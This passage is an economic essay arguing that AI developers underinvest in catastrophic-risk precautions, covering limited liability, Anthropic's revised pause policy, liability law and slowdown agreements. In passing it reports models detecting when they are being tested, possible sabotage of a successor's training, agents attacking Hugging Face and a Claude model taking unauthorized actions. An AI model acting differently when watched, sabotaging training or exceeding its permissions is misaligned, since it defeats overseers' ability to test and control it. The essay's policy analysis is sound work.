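A developer could also cause more harm than it can pay for. Its shareholders lose at most the value of their shares, and the victims bear whatever the company can't pay. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

Customers are unlikely to make up for this, because they can't see most precautions and so can't easily tell which developers are careful. A seller's reputation keeps it honest only if buyers are reasonably likely to discover skimping. Outside testing helps less than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

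Customers also cannot learn much from experience, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose each developer in one group has a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and each developer in another has a 0.05% risk. Telling the groups apart by counting catastrophes would take a total of about 47,000 years of operation in each group. Near misses are more common, but they are informative only if they have the same causes as catastrophes.

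Finally, one careful developer can't protect the world from the others. If five developers each have a 0.1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe and one halves its own, the total falls only from about 0.5% to 0.45%. If the careful developer then loses enough customers that a careless rival expands and doubles its own risk, the total rises to 0.55%.

The argument holds without some of these premises. A developer that can't pay for all the harm it might do to outsiders will spend too little on prevention, even if everyone knows the exact risks and it has no rivals. Customers don't correct the problem because they can't see the precautions and lack the experience to judge them, and competition makes it worse. The most doubtful assumption is that developers care only about profit, since executives may also care about strangers and presumably want to survive a catastrophe themselves.

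Bengio and colleagues say, more cautiously, that rapid development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risks, and that most risk management is still voluntary. They consider some harms well documented and others uncertain but potentially severe. Governments therefore risk adopting measures that don't work if they act early, and leaving people exposed if they wait for proof. The case that markets neglect catastrophic risk rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, because there has not yet been an AI catastrophe to test it against.

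### A precaution worth $5 billion that earns $0.5 billion

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. A precaution that cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05% is worth 0.0005 × $10 trillion, or $5 billion a year, to society. But the developer can lose only $1 trillion, so the precaution is worth $0.5 billion a year to the developer.

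| Yearly cost of the precaution | Net result for the developer | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | +$0.2 billion | +$4.7 billion |
| $2 billion | −$1.5 billion | +$3 billion |
| $7 billion | −$6.5 billion | −$2 billion |

Precautions that cost between $0.5 billion and $5 billion a year are worth taking, but a developer interested only in money won't take them.

Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of which real precautions these might be. Screening traffic with classifiers that add 1% to computing costs would cost the company at most $0.7 billion a year, and probably much less, so the screening might well pay for itself. By the earlier estimate, staying one month behind schedule for a year would cost about $6.5 billion in revenue, or between $1 billion and $6.5 billion in profit, and most of that range is in the gap.

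The gap also grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the harm were $20 trillion, the precaution would be worth $10 billion to society but still only $0.5 billion to the developer. A struggling developer worth $10 billion would gain only $5 million from the same precaution.

### Whether commercial safety work closes the gap

Optimists have several reasons to think that selling ordinary safety also protects against catastrophe. Each reason applies much better to some kinds of safety work than to others.

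| Reason for optimism | Work that customers pay for | Work that they don't pay for |
|---|---|---|
| The same techniques serve both purposes | Training agents to follow instructions and ignore an attacker's | Checking whether a model would sabotage the training of its successor |
| Visible incidents create demand | Permissions and logs that limit what an agent can do in the customer's systems | Containing unreleased models during the developer's own tests |
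| Revenue funds safety research | More accurate coding models | Research on how models learn to deceive, published for rivals to use |
| Careful companies shape norms | Policies and certificates that satisfy a security questionnaire | Holding back a model until its safeguards are ready |

Commercial safety work and protection against catastrophe share some techniques. OpenAI's training on human ratings, for example, made GPT-3 both less harmful and much easier to sell. But customers pay to fix only the faults that affect them. A model could work perfectly for every customer and still behave differently when it had an opportunity to influence how its developer trained the next model. Customers also want protection against ordinary hackers, but few need a developer to protect its model weights from the most capable governments. Anthropic (2026) cited a report by the research organisation RAND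 that called that level of security "currently not possible".

Incidents can create a strong demand for safety, though not necessarily among customers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's customers mostly stayed, but more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the letter led directly to training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

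Fixing visible faults helps prevent a catastrophe only if smaller incidents come first and resemble it. A developer that fixes every visible fault may still be unprepared for a disaster that gives no warning.

Revenue helps, because studying the most capable models is expensive. But a rich developer doesn't necessarily have a reason to spend its money on safety. The developer in the example would gain only $0.5 billion from the precaution even if it had $100 billion in the bank. Revenue also pays for faster progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

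The argument about norms has better evidence. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, but that companies can sometimes cooperate to solve this. Cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other, gain more from acting together, lose less if a rival doesn't cooperate, gain less by failing to cooperate themselves, and expect to suffer if nobody cooperates. A careful company can improve some of these conditions by letting outsiders check its work or sharing safety research.

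Anthropic calls its version of this idea a "race to the top". Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic.

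Written safety policies have spread quickly. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. These frameworks also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a framework costs little to write, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, which could have cost it more money than any other promise it made.

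### What happened to the pause commitment

When Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, it said the policy implicitly required a temporary pause in training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures. It hoped rivals would adopt the same standard and compete to meet it.

Williams and Freund explain that the first version of the commitment let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

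In February 2026 Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The revision fits the $10 trillion example fairly well. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, which it said it had introduced at reasonable cost. It turned the more demanding measures, some of which it thought might be impossible without collective action, into recommendations for the whole industry.

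Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations:

- It is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall.

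Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it doesn't necessarily promise to delay while it does so.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have spurred wider action. They came to view the revision more favourably because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because they thought the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

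*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its new policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest model had reached the threshold by itself. Under the February version of the policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue published safety goals, but not to pause.

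### Two essays and a six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) accepted much of the argument about markets. He wrote that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and that companies must improve their models more slowly. His two main reasons for slowing down were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

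Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The other two need cooperation, which Amodei thought could allow more time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

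Many people at the leading companies agree that no developer can slow down alone. The employees who signed the July letter blamed "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In an essay quoted in Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It had no plans to release a more powerful internal model but wasn't slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

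On 30 November, however, Anthropic did slow down a little by itself. It had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). This may partly be the delay its prospectus had already disclosed. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects including alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

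By the method used earlier for a one-month delay, being six weeks behind schedule for six weeks would cost Anthropic about $1 billion in revenue, or between $150 million and $1 billion in profit. If the delay reduced risk as much as the precaution in the example, it would be worth $750 million to a company valued at $1.5 trillion. The delay could therefore pay for itself even if Anthropic cared only about money. A delay long enough for rivals to overtake Anthropic would be much harder to justify financially.

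Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have been relieved that the delay wasn't longer. Karpf (2026) had pointed out in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf thinks we can't rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, because its moral concerns and its financial interests don't align.

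### How law could change the sum

In the example, a precaution that costs $2 billion leaves the developer $1.5 billion worse off, although society gains $3 billion. Governments could make up the difference in several ways.

Larger damages after a catastrophe wouldn't help, because the developer can't pay more than it has. A negligence rule does slightly better than strict liability. If a court would clear any developer that had taken the precaution, taking it removes the whole expected liability of $1 billion (0.1% × $1 trillion) instead of half of it, but the precaution still costs more than $1 billion.

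In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed punishing near misses while the company can still pay. Suppose near misses are 50 times as likely as catastrophes, so the developer has a 5% chance of one each year, and the precaution halves both risks. A court could add $180 billion to the damages for each near miss, which is a fiftieth of the $9 trillion the developer could never pay after a catastrophe. The precaution would then save the developer another $4.5 billion a year in expected damages (2.5% × $180 billion), bringing its total gain to $5 billion, the same as society's.

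Courts would find this hard because they would have to estimate how often near misses become catastrophes, and a precaution might prevent one but not the other. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm. If a near miss did $100 million of harm, Weil's approach would require punitive damages of 1,800 times that amount.

Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but thinks liability alone won't make AI safe. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

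Mandatory testing makes the precaution a condition of selling the model. A developer would comply if the expected penalty for evading the rule was more than $1.5 billion, for example a $3 billion fine with a better than even chance of being caught. Developers also lose less by delaying under testing rules, because rivals have to wait too. In June, Anthropic called for binding audits of the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, Amodei added that the law should block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

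Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Even with penalties, an unsafe model could pass the evaluators' tests if it detected that it was being tested.

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk every year, but insurers can't cover a $10 trillion loss. If the law required $100 billion of cover, the precaution would lower the expected payout by only $50 million a year.

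A shared fund could add to the incentive to prevent a catastrophe. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and after a larger accident all of them contribute to a pool, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion. Suppose four other developers, each also worth $1 trillion, had to help pay for a catastrophe that the first one caused. The precaution would save those four a total of $2 billion a year, so they would have a reason to inspect their rival's safeguards or help pay for the precaution. But the nuclear law also caps the industry's liability, which leaves operators with little financial reason to prevent harm above the cap.

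### Agreements to slow down

Developers could also agree among themselves. Suppose A and B are considering a delay, and a catastrophe at either would ruin both. Each delay reduces the risk enough to be worth $0.5 billion to each company. A company that delays loses $2 billion of business, $1.2 billion of which goes to its rival. These are the results in billions of dollars, compared with neither delaying:

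| | B delays | B doesn't delay |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A +0.2, B +0.2 | A −1.5, B +1.7 |
| **A doesn't delay** | A +1.7, B −1.5 | A 0, B 0 |

A is $1.5 billion better off if it doesn't delay, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So neither delays, although both would be better off if both did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would solve it if each company could verify that the other was delaying and faced an expected penalty of more than $1.5 billion for cheating.

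An agreement can stop competition from making safety worse, but it doesn't make the companies count the harm to everyone else, so they would still agree only to delays that benefit them. If a joint delay cost each of them $1.2 billion instead of $0.8 billion, neither would want it. Yet with $10 trillion of harm at stake, the two delays would be worth $10 billion to society, or $7.6 billion after subtracting the companies' costs.

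Competition law may also hinder cooperation on safety, because competitors who agree to slow their products can look like a cartel. On 18 September, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*). The *Lawfare* article argues that legal uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating on safety and that policymakers should offer clearer protection.

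Others think companies already have enough freedom to cooperate. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing legal routes allow joint safety work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption could help companies keep prices high or exclude newcomers in the name of safety. A government could avoid much of this problem by setting the limits itself, since companies that obey the same law don't need a deal with each other.
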